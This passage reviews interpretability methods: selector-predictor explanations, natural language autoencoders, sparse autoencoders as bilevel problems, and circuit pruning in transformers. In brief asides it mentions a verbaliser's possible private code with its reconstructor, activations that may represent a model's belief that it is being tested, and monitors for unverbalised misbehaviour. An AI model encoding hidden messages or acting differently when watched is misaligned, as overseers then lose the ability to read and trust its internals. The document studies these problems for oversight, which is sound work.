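Here l is the loss of a predictor that reads the full texts, and ε is the tolerated increase. This puts simplicity in the outer objective and accuracy in a constraint, as Gauderis and colleagues recommend. GenSPP starts with a population of random selectors, trains a predictor for each, favours the selectors with the best results, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next generation. It does not use hypergradients.

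On a set of social media posts, GenSPP matched the words that people had marked as hateful better than four other methods did, with an F1 score of 42.6 against 36.2 for the next best. It selected 0.75 words per post on average, while the others selected about 3.4. Its classification score was lower, at 69.7 against 73.9 for the best of the other methods. A run took 78 minutes instead of about four, even though no post was longer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), so the method may be too slow for long texts.

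Using a new predictor prevents interlocking, but the selector can still encode the answer in its choice of words. GenSPP selected no words from harmless posts, which Ruggeri and Signorelli present as useful flexibility. But the predictor can then identify a harmless post from the empty selection, so the selector has already made the decision. They also tested GenSPP on synthetic strings of 20 letters, designed so that identifying the class requires all three letters of a pattern such as "aba". GenSPP selected only 2.3 letters on average and still had a classification score of 99.0, so its choice of letters probably revealed part of the answer.

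Some work on graphs uses parts of the idea. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) trains an explainer in an outer problem and controls the size of its explanations with a penalty based on a target rate r. The penalty is zero if the explainer keeps each edge with probability r, and it grows as the probabilities move away from r in either direction, whereas an L1 penalty always favours fewer edges. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) retrains a surrogate network on graphs whose edge weights come from an explanation, then uses the surrogate to improve that explanation. In recommender systems, *Bi-NAS* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a bilevel search for a different purpose, to design the network that produces the explanations.

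Natural language autoencoders also reward an explainer for helping another model. A language model, the verbaliser, describes one of a network's internal activations in English, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning and earns a higher reward when the reconstructor's squared error is smaller. Both models train to reduce the same error, so they can take turns training and need no hypergradient. SMaT needs nested optimisation problems because its student and explainer minimise different losses on different data.

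A verbaliser could easily develop a private code with its reconstructor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a safeguard, a penalty that grows as the verbaliser's wording moves away from its style at the start of this training. There is also some evidence that other models can read information in the descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test in which a language model answered questions about hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. It had not been trained as the reconstructor, so it could not have learned a private code.

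Readable descriptions can still be wrong. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, the descriptions became more useful for predicting the network's behaviour but also contained more details that the context did not support. They trace part of the problem to the reward, which depends on a single best guess at the activation. Suppose an activation is one number. One description fits −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. In both cases the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the two descriptions earn the same reward even though they mean different things. Lek and colleagues propose rewarding the verbaliser according to the whole range of activations that fit its description.

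*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises the further difficulty that altering an activation may not show whether a description of it is correct. An explainer might describe an activation as representing the network's belief that someone is testing it. Experiments that alter the activation could seem to confirm this, but they would give the same results if the activation represented only the artificial style of the prompt or the formatting of a benchmark.

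## Sparse autoencoders as a bilevel problem, from 2023

Most of the explanations described so far consist of parts of the input, such as words, pixels or edges. These parts cannot express everything a network might respond to. For example, a film review can be sarcastic even if no single word in it is, so a list of three words would not tell a reader that the network had detected sarcasm. The alternative is to explain a prediction with features that the network computes, which must be found in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 of these numbers for every token at every layer.

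Reading the numbers one at a time often fails because one number may respond to several unrelated concepts. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) describes a common explanation, the superposition hypothesis. A space of 2,304 dimensions has at most 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore give each concept its own direction and represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The overlaps between directions would cause little interference if only a few concepts were present at once. Each activation would then be a sum of a few directions from a very large set, which sparse coding can be used to find.

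In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models. An SAE is a fast approximation to sparse coding. Larger SAEs soon followed, including one with 16 million latents for GPT-4. A latent is one entry of the sparse code, and each latent has an atom, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) mentions latents that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script.

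### Replacing the solver with a formula

Let x be an activation, D a dictionary whose columns are the atoms, and z a code with one entry per atom. Sparse coding solves

minimise Σₓ ( ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ) over D and over one code z ≥ 0 for each x

with every atom at most one unit long. This is Olshausen and Field's objective with activations in place of image patches. The codes have no negative entries because a concept is either absent or present to some degree. Without the limit on length, the optimiser could evade the penalty by doubling every atom and halving every code.

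For a fixed dictionary, finding z is a lasso problem, and a solver needs many steps for each activation. Researchers often train on hundreds of millions of activations, so they replace the solver with a formula:

z = g(Wᵀx + b)
x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W, adds a bias b and applies a function g, such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂. Gradient descent trains W, b, D and c together to lower the sparse coding objective. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because one compute-intensive round of training replaces a separate search for every input.

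### The inner problem in the encoder

Hindupur and colleagues rewrite the SAE as two nested problems:

- outer: minimise Σₓ ( ‖x − Dz(x)‖² + λR(z(x)) ) over D, W and b
- inner: z(x) is the π in S that minimises ‖v − π‖², where v = Wᵀx + b

R is a sparsity penalty, and S is the set of codes that the encoder can produce. The inner problem projects v onto S, which means it returns the point of S closest to v. Different choices of S give different encoders, and the table shows the outputs of three of them for v = (3, 0.8, −0.5).

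| Encoder | Rule | Code | Region where one latent is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | closest vector without negative entries | (3, 0.8, 0) | everything on one side of a flat boundary |
| TopK, k = 1 | closest such vector with at most k non-zero entries | (3, 0, 0) | a union of pyramids |
| JumpReLU, θ = 1 | keep entries above θ, drop the rest | (3, 0, 0) | everything on one side of a flat boundary |

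JumpReLU combines two projections, ReLU and a step function H, in the formula ReLU(v − θ) + θH(v − θ). H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, and is a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones. JumpReLU is a one-sided hard threshold. ReLU with a negative bias is instead a one-sided soft threshold, so it shrinks the values it keeps, as the lasso does.

Unlike in sparse coding, the inner problem in an SAE contains neither the dictionary nor the reconstruction error. The encoder returns the allowed code closest to v, even if another code would rebuild x better. Training needs no special method for hypergradients, because each projection has a formula that ordinary backpropagation can differentiate. The exception is JumpReLU's threshold, which needs a straight-through estimator. The bilevel form is therefore more useful for working out what an SAE will miss than for training it.

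A latent can represent a single concept only if it is active exactly where that concept occurs. Suppose a network represents small, medium and large quantities at 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent can switch on above 1.5 or below 2.5, but not for the medium quantity alone. In TopK, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents, which gives its region a more flexible shape, but Hindupur and colleagues find that TopK latents still separate concepts mainly by angle. TopK also activates the same number of latents, k, for every input, so no single k suits both a concept that varies in six dimensions, which needs about six latents, and a one-dimensional concept, which needs one.

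Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder, SpaDE, that avoids both limits. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space, and the code depends on the distances to the prototypes:

z = sparsemax( −λ‖x − w₁‖², −λ‖x − w₂‖², … )

SMaT uses the sparsemax function to weight attention heads. With squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, the code is (0.6, 0.4, 0) when λ = 1 and (1, 0, 0) when λ = 10. The number of active latents can therefore vary from input to input.

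They compared the four encoders on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. F1 measures how well one latent picks out one cluster, where 1 is perfect. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, and at most 0.5 on one that it could not. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions, while the other encoders adapted to that number. On activations from DINOv2, an image network, SpaDE's best latents matched the ten classes of photographs more closely than the other encoders' did, with perfect scores for a few classes, such as French horns and gas pumps.

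These tests suit SpaDE because its prototypes work well when concepts form compact, separate clusters, and because all the concepts tested were mutually exclusive. The shares in a SpaDE code add up to 1, so a latent for one concept has to lose weight when another switches on. This could be a handicap when a text combines several concepts, such as a sarcastic text in Hebrew about bridges. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of fitting the encoder to the data and say that no encoder is best for everything.

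### The amortisation gap

Even when the concepts are simple directions, a single pass through the encoder may find the wrong ones. Take three atoms of length 1 in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and an encoder with tied weights (W = D). The encoder then takes the inner product of x with each atom. Neighbouring atoms have an inner product of 0.5, and the outer two have −0.5.

If the only active feature is the atom at 0 degrees with strength 1, the inner products are (1, 0.5, −0.5), and ReLU gives (1, 0.5, 0). The 0.5 is a false activation. A bias of −0.5 removes it but also halves the true activation. The table gives the results at other strengths. The last column contains the solutions to the sparse coding problem, solved separately for each input with λ = 0.2.

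| Strength of the feature at 0° | ReLU, no bias | ReLU, bias −0.5 | Solved for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.4, 0.2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.3, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | (1.9, 0, 0) |

With the bias, the encoder misses a weak feature, and a strong one still activates its neighbour. The solver finds the right atom every time and takes only 0.1 off its strength, because it corrects its first estimate. For a strength of 1, that estimate is (0.9, 0.4, 0), similar to the encoder's output. The solver then rebuilds x from this code and removes the second atom, which adds too much.

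Separate encoder weights would fix the outer two atoms but not the middle one. The atom at 60 degrees is exactly the sum of the atoms at 0 and 120 degrees, so the inner product of any latent's weights with the middle atom is the sum of their inner products with the outer two. It therefore cannot be positive when both of the others are zero or negative. A bias can make up for this at one strength, but not at every strength.

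O'Neill and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose there are more features than dimensions, at most K ≥ 2 features are active at once, and the activations have enough dimensions, M, for a good solver to recover the features exactly. An encoder that consists of one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity must still get some codes wrong, because the vectors Wᵀx + b all lie on a flat sheet with at most M dimensions, and the nonlinearity cannot bend that sheet to pass through every sparse code. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones.

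The theorem shows that the gap exists, but not how large it is. It also covers all combinations of features, including ones that never occur in practice. O'Neill and colleagues therefore tried encoders with extra layers on GPT-2, an early language model, and found that these encoders could produce more interpretable features than a standard SAE.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether more training data would close the gap. The tests used artificial 47-dimensional activations generated from 100 known features, ten of them active at a time, and scored each method by the average correlation between the true and recovered features. Sparse coding with a separate solution for every input rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 with 1,000 training examples. The SAEs did not catch up, however many examples they had.

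Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the SAEs' dictionaries were a larger problem than their encoders, because the dictionary atoms pointed in the wrong directions. When they kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoders with the solver, the codes hardly improved. When they gave the solver the true dictionary, it scored at least 0.95 even with 10,000 features. This fits the bilevel picture, in which the outer problem adjusts the dictionary to the codes from the inner problem. An inner solver that stops too early has a similar effect on penalty weights.

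Sparse coding recovered the true atoms poorly at larger sizes. With 5,000 features, its learned atoms had an average cosine of about 0.25 with the true ones (1 would be a perfect match), and its scores were close to the SAEs'. Its advantage was also small on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the codes for eight text tasks, using dictionaries of 16,384 atoms for Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% with sparse coding, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with the raw activations.

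### Merged and absorbed features

Even a perfect solver would not remove every error, because the wrong features can score better on the objective. Suppose two features of length 1, at right angles to each other, always occur together. Two latents, one for each feature, can reconstruct them perfectly, and so can a single latent whose atom points halfway between them. The two latents each have an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. The single latent has an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. The single latent also fits a tighter limit on the L0 count, which is one instead of two.

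Merging two features becomes a problem when one implies the other but not the reverse. For example, the word "short" begins with S, as do many other words. If the latent for "short" includes some of the "begins with S" direction, the more general latent for "begins with S" can stay off whenever "short" appears. Someone examining the general latent would conclude that it detected words beginning with S, although it would miss "short" and perhaps "small" too. Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in 2024 and found it in hundreds of SAEs. A related problem is feature splitting, in which a latent for mathematics, for example, splits into latents for algebra, geometry and so on.

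Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove that penalties applied to each input separately favour both faults. Let the general and the specific feature have strengths z₁ and z₂ on some input, and let the specific latent take over a share α of the general feature. The L1 cost for that input becomes

(1 − α)z₁ + √( (αz₁)² + z₂² )

With both strengths equal to 1, this falls from 2 at α = 0 to 1.62 at α = 0.5 and 1.41 at α = 1. It decreases throughout, so there is no barrier to gradient descent reaching full absorption. With TopK, the benefit comes only at α = 1, when the general latent switches off and frees a place for another latent.

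The lemma assumes that the reconstruction stays equally good. For full absorption, this holds exactly only if the two features have the same ratio of strengths every time they occur together, because one atom can point in only one direction. In real features this ratio probably varies, which may be why absorption is often partial.

Jin and colleagues propose a penalty computed across a batch of inputs. For each pair of latents with similar atoms, it adds the Euclidean norms of their activations over the batch. Suppose the general feature occurs alone in three texts and with the specific one in a fourth, always with strength 1. Without absorption, the norms are √4 and 1, for a total of 3. With full absorption, they are √3 and √2, for a total of 3.15. The L1 penalty is instead lower with full absorption, at 4.41 compared with 5 without absorption.

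The new cost function still allows partial absorption. In this example, the total is lowest, at 2.91, when the specific latent absorbs 37% of the general feature. That share falls as the general feature occurs alone more often. Jin and colleagues measured a median ratio of 82 between the two features' summed squares in SAEs with 65,536 latents. At that ratio, the share would be about 10%. The condition for their guarantee held in 88.1% of the absorption cases they checked.

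*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar fault in SAEs for images to the same source. An SAE penalises the code for each patch of an image separately, so shuffling the patches would not change its loss. The objective therefore doesn't favour one latent that covers a whole staircase over several that cover scattered pieces of it. The paper's version adds a term that encourages neighbouring patches to share part of their codes. It recovered the true concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 artificial settings. On DINOv2, its latents also matched concepts better, but it reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

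### Dead latents

Some latents never switch on. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, and its slope there is also zero. If a latent's input to ReLU becomes negative for all the training data, its encoder weights receive no gradient and it stays off, much like a feature whose penalty starts too high in a bilevel search. These dead latents waste part of the dictionary. Earlier remedies included restarting them with new weights, giving them an artificial gradient, and adding a separate loss to train them.

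Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that these remedies treat a symptom. When atoms are similar to each other, a tiny change in x can make the best sparse code jump from one atom to another. A single linear map followed by ReLU cannot follow such jumps, and latents die as it tries. Their remedy changes the penalty to

λ₁ Σ wᵢzᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢ²

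The squared term makes the best code change more smoothly with x. Each latent also has its own weight wᵢ. Training lowers this weight for latents with a high average activation and raises it for the others, so important latents are shrunk less. This rule alone would permanently turn off any latent with low activation early in training, so training keeps all the weights equal during a warm-up.

On artificial data with 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, the method had no dead latents when the atoms were unrelated, while TopK had some. When the atoms had an expected cosine of 0.9 (about 26 degrees apart), more than 95% of TopK's latents were dead, compared with about 41% for the new method. Chaudhry and colleagues also report fewer dead latents on two language models, with reconstruction about as good as other SAEs.

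### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

If an SAE found the network's own features, training it again from a different random start should find them again. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 on Llama-3-8B, and only about 30% of the features recurred. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features that failed to recur included some of those ranked most important.

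They ranked features by how much setting each one to zero worsened the language model's predictions. They counted a feature as matched if the other SAE had an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run. In the five worst-affected models, only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly picked features would have had no match.

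The cause was a single direction that holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers, because a few activations in these models are enormous. The three atoms in the plane show why an SAE handles this badly. A signal along the middle atom has the code (0, 1, 0), but (1, 0, 1) rebuilds it just as well. With k = 2, TopK does not favour either code, because it limits how many latents are active and not how strongly. The L1 norms of the codes are 1 and 2, so an L1 penalty favours the single aligned atom. In a real dictionary, a great many sets of atoms can add up to the dominant direction, and every random start leads to a different set. The atoms in such a set also cancel each other's sideways parts, so deleting one leaves the rest unbalanced and does a lot of damage. This is why these accidental features rank so high.

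The table gives the percentage of the top 50 features that also appear in another run. Gated SAEs compute which latents are active separately from how strong they are.

| Model | Variance along one direction | TopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
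| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |

Newer designs had abandoned the L1 penalty, largely because of shrinkage, but Delisle and Tan found that adding a small one to the other designs increased agreement on the top 50 features. For Gated SAEs on GPT-2, agreement rose from 11% to 98%. For TopK SAEs, it rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

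Agreement between runs does not prove that the features mean anything. Even with the penalty, 73% of the TopK SAEs' top 50 features pointed partly along the dominant direction, compared with 93.6% without it. Delisle and Tan's main remedy, removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards, raised agreement on the top 50 to at least 73% in every affected model. Across the whole dictionary, agreement stayed between 44% and 68%, so roughly half of all features still depended on the random start.

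The dominant direction also inflates explained variance, the usual measure of quality. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

Too little training data also makes features less reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features closely matched reference features. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found any particular set of features.

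### Whether the features are useful

Researchers usually measure how interpretable a latent is by having a language model write a description of it from texts that activate it, then use that description to predict which new texts will activate it. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, used such a score to compare levels of sparsity on Gemma-2-2B. TopK SAEs with 128 active latents tended to be less interpretable than those with 32, as we would expect if sparsity helps interpretability.

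Balagansky and colleagues removed most of that difference by changing the training. Their version reconstructs each activation from its strongest latent alone, then from the strongest two, and so on up to 128, and minimises the average error. It scored almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32. The order in which latents contribute may therefore matter as much as how many there are. The study used no human readers and covered only one model.

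The score tests only whether a description fits a latent, so it would be just as high if the latent had nothing to do with how the network works. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often scored higher than the reference, although they shared few of its features. If dictionaries with such different features can all be interpretable, the score cannot show which one the network uses.

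SAEs have failed to outperform simpler methods in several tests on practical tasks. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers trained on SAE codes did no better than classifiers trained on the raw activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, where both classifiers reached 92.21%. In an image network, Klindt and colleagues found that k-means, a decades-old clustering method, gave more interpretable features than SAEs did.

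Interventions test more directly whether features affect the network. Delisle and Tan changed the activations of five features to make a model switch between "is" and "are" as the subject of a sentence changed. A switch counted only if the model did not also react to a change in some other noun. When they chose the features from the uncorrected top 50, the intervention never worked for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded features along the dominant direction, it worked in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases respectively. For Gemma-2-2B, it worked about 64% of the time with or without the correction. Some SAE features clearly affect behaviour, but how reliably varies greatly between models.

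In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) defend SAEs, arguing that many of the negative results come from reading latents one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the days of the week lie on a loop, and colours lie on a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. Moving an activation along such a curve, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly.

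Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways an SAE can represent a loop. In capture, a few latents act as coordinates that together describe every point. In tiling, each latent covers one stretch of the loop. For a loop of days, tiling with one latent per day keeps only one active at a time, while capture with two coordinates uses both on most days. The pressure towards few active latents therefore favours tiling, even though coordinates would describe the loop as a whole. On artificial data, capture worked best with about four active latents, which matched how the data were made. With many more, the SAEs used redundant latents with mixed roles, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. They found that SAEs for real language models mix capture and tiling in the same way.

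This could explain several of the failures. A loop can be divided into stretches in many equally good ways, so different random starts would give different latents. Changing one latent would push the activation off the loop. If this explanation is right, groups of latents should recur between runs even when individual latents do not, and Gerasimov and colleagues reported in 2026 that the groups largely do. The explanation does not account for Delisle and Tan's result, because the unstable features there came from one straight line.

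The defence complicates the search for short explanations, because if the meaningful unit is a group of latents, the number of active latents is no longer a good measure of simplicity, and someone has to find the groups. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the groups in artificial data by looking at which latents tended to activate together or exclude each other. They consider this kind of analysis the best available for now, though unreliable when latents have mixed roles.

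### Descriptions in place of dictionaries

Another response is to give up the dictionary. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs taught its researchers a great deal, but that SAE outputs "don't speak for themselves" and still need expert interpretation. The natural language autoencoder replaces the sparse code with a paragraph of English. The verbaliser writes the paragraph, and the reconstructor turns it back into an activation.

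In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), both models start as copies of the network under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation as an input. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of the text that led to each activation, which was enough to explain 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then raised this to between 60% and 80%. Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs explained 67% to 88% of the variance outside the dominant direction, though they used different models and prepared the data differently.

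An SAE can describe an activation only as a sum of atoms from a fixed list, so it cannot express a concept missing from the list. Describing the activation in sentences avoids this limit and can also show how concepts relate to each other. For example, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Sentences describing the model's activations suggested that it had inferred the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

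They also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", the model seemed to be planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet with the new rhyme about half the time.

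Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the false details in the descriptions usually fit the right theme, such as the wrong king from the right dynasty. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. By contrast, an SAE's code shows exactly which latents are active and how strongly, but a reader has to work out what the latents mean.

The large interpretability teams have become less interested in breaking networks down completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and co-authors, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly practical problems. Research on SAEs continued, and the June update in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new kind that averages over whole turns of a conversation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported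 that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models into interpretable components. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that they do not put into words. Lindsey describes translating activations into text as one of the more tractable approaches. Anthropic already uses it in some of its monitors, but does not yet consider it reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

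## Cutting a network down to a sparse circuit, from 2024

A feature dictionary shows what a network represents at one layer, but not how the network computes one feature from others. To find that computation, researchers treat the network as a graph, where nodes are components and edges are the flow of information between them. They then look for a circuit, a small part of the graph that behaves like the whole network on one task. This is much like looking for a small input mask, except that the mask covers the network's internal parts.

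### Masks on the connections between components

The components of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, are attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and all later components take their input from this total. A component's input is therefore the sum of all the earlier outputs, and each term in that sum is an edge from an earlier component.

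Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put a mask z on every edge:

input to component i = Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ ]

Here yⱼ is the output of an earlier component j on the original text, and ỹⱼ is its output on a corrupted version of that text. One task uses sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The corrupted version has different names. Removing an edge replaces yⱼ with ỹⱼ, which is also an ordinary activation, so it disturbs the network less than replacing yⱼ with zero would.

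The method looks for the circuit C that solves

minimise KL(full network's output ‖ circuit's output) subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. |C| and |G| are the numbers of edges in the circuit and in the whole network, so c is the share of edges to remove. The masks are Louizos and colleagues' hard concrete gates. To enforce the constraint, Edge Pruning adds

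λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

to the loss, where s is the current sparsity and t is a target. Gradient ascent raises λ₁ and λ₂ while gradient descent adjusts the masks, much as Bastings and colleagues controlled the length of a rationale. Runs usually settled slightly below t, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a target above 1, which no circuit can reach. The user therefore has only rough control over the number of edges. A second set of masks can switch off all the edges that leave a component at once. Without it, training had difficulty reaching high sparsity.

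The table compares Edge Pruning with two earlier methods on the naming task in GPT-2, with 96.6% of edges removed. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
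| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Picking one of the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than guessing. On two simpler tasks, the earlier methods were competitive at low sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on two tiny transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. Edge Pruning recovered both exactly.

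They then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, on logical expressions such as "(not False) and True". Of the model's 3,872,820 edges, the circuit for prompts with an instruction kept 1,041 and the circuit for prompts with worked examples kept 1,464, so both removed more than 99.96%. With an instruction, the circuit was right on 79.25% of the test expressions, compared with 82% for the full model. With worked examples, it was right on 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about one expression in ten, so these scores make the circuits look slightly closer to the model than they are.

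The circuits had 653 edges in common. Two random sets of the same sizes would share less than one on average, so the model probably uses much of the same computation for both kinds of prompt.

Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 high-end GPUs to find these circuits and could interpret only a small region of one circuit. A thousand edges are hard to interpret, and each edge connects whole attention heads or MLP layers, so knowing that an edge exists does not reveal what passes along it. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that a circuit can reproduce the network's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the network computes them.

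### Training a network with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to get readable circuits by making every layer of the network sparse, not only the last layer as Wong and colleagues had done. If each neuron has only a few connections, the network is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

Each training step has two parts:

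1. Update all the weights with Adam, a standard optimiser.
2. In every weight matrix, keep the largest weights and set the rest to zero.

This is close to the iterative hard thresholding that Koriche and colleagues used for linear explanations. A weight set to zero still receives a gradient, so it can become nonzero again later. The share of nonzero weights falls gradually during the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network. When they replaced the simple cut-off with hard concrete gates, the loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity.

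Most of the models had eight layers and learned from Python code. To look for circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, for instance whether a single or a double quotation mark closes a string. For each task, they solve

minimise task loss(m) + c Σ mᵢ, where mᵢ = 1 if τᵢ > 0 and 0 otherwise

The trainable number τᵢ determines whether the circuit includes node i, and c is the penalty for each included node. The nodes are much smaller than Edge Pruning's, since each is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Training adjusts τᵢ with a variant of the straight-through estimator.

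Removing a node means fixing its activation at its average over the training data. Gao and colleagues preferred this to substituting activations from a corrupted text, which can hide part of a circuit. Suppose the original and corrupted versions of a program use the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type. The nodes that copy the name then have the same activations in both versions, so the substitution changes nothing, even if the task depends on those nodes.

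After optimising the masks, Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The penalty c and seven other settings need tuning, so an outer search runs the pruning 256 times for each model and task. When sparse and dense models had the same loss on ordinary code, circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many edges. Circuit size is only a proxy for readability, so they also chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each.

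### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. It relies on an attention head, which compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then copies a "value" from the tokens that match best. The computation has three steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has a positive activation on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
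2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is constant, so the head takes its value mainly from the opening quotation mark.
3. A positive value raises the probability of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

The main components of this circuit have 41 edges in the whole network, nine of which are in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit that decides whether one or two brackets should close a list. Its components have 283 edges, and the simplified account omits other components that have another 1,217.

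The bracket circuit still provides some of the best evidence that such explanations can be true. It measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the unpruned model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues found this failure in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. This result tests the explanation on new inputs, which a low task loss cannot do.

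They also removed each circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact. Performance on the tasks collapsed, so the nodes are necessary as well as sufficient.

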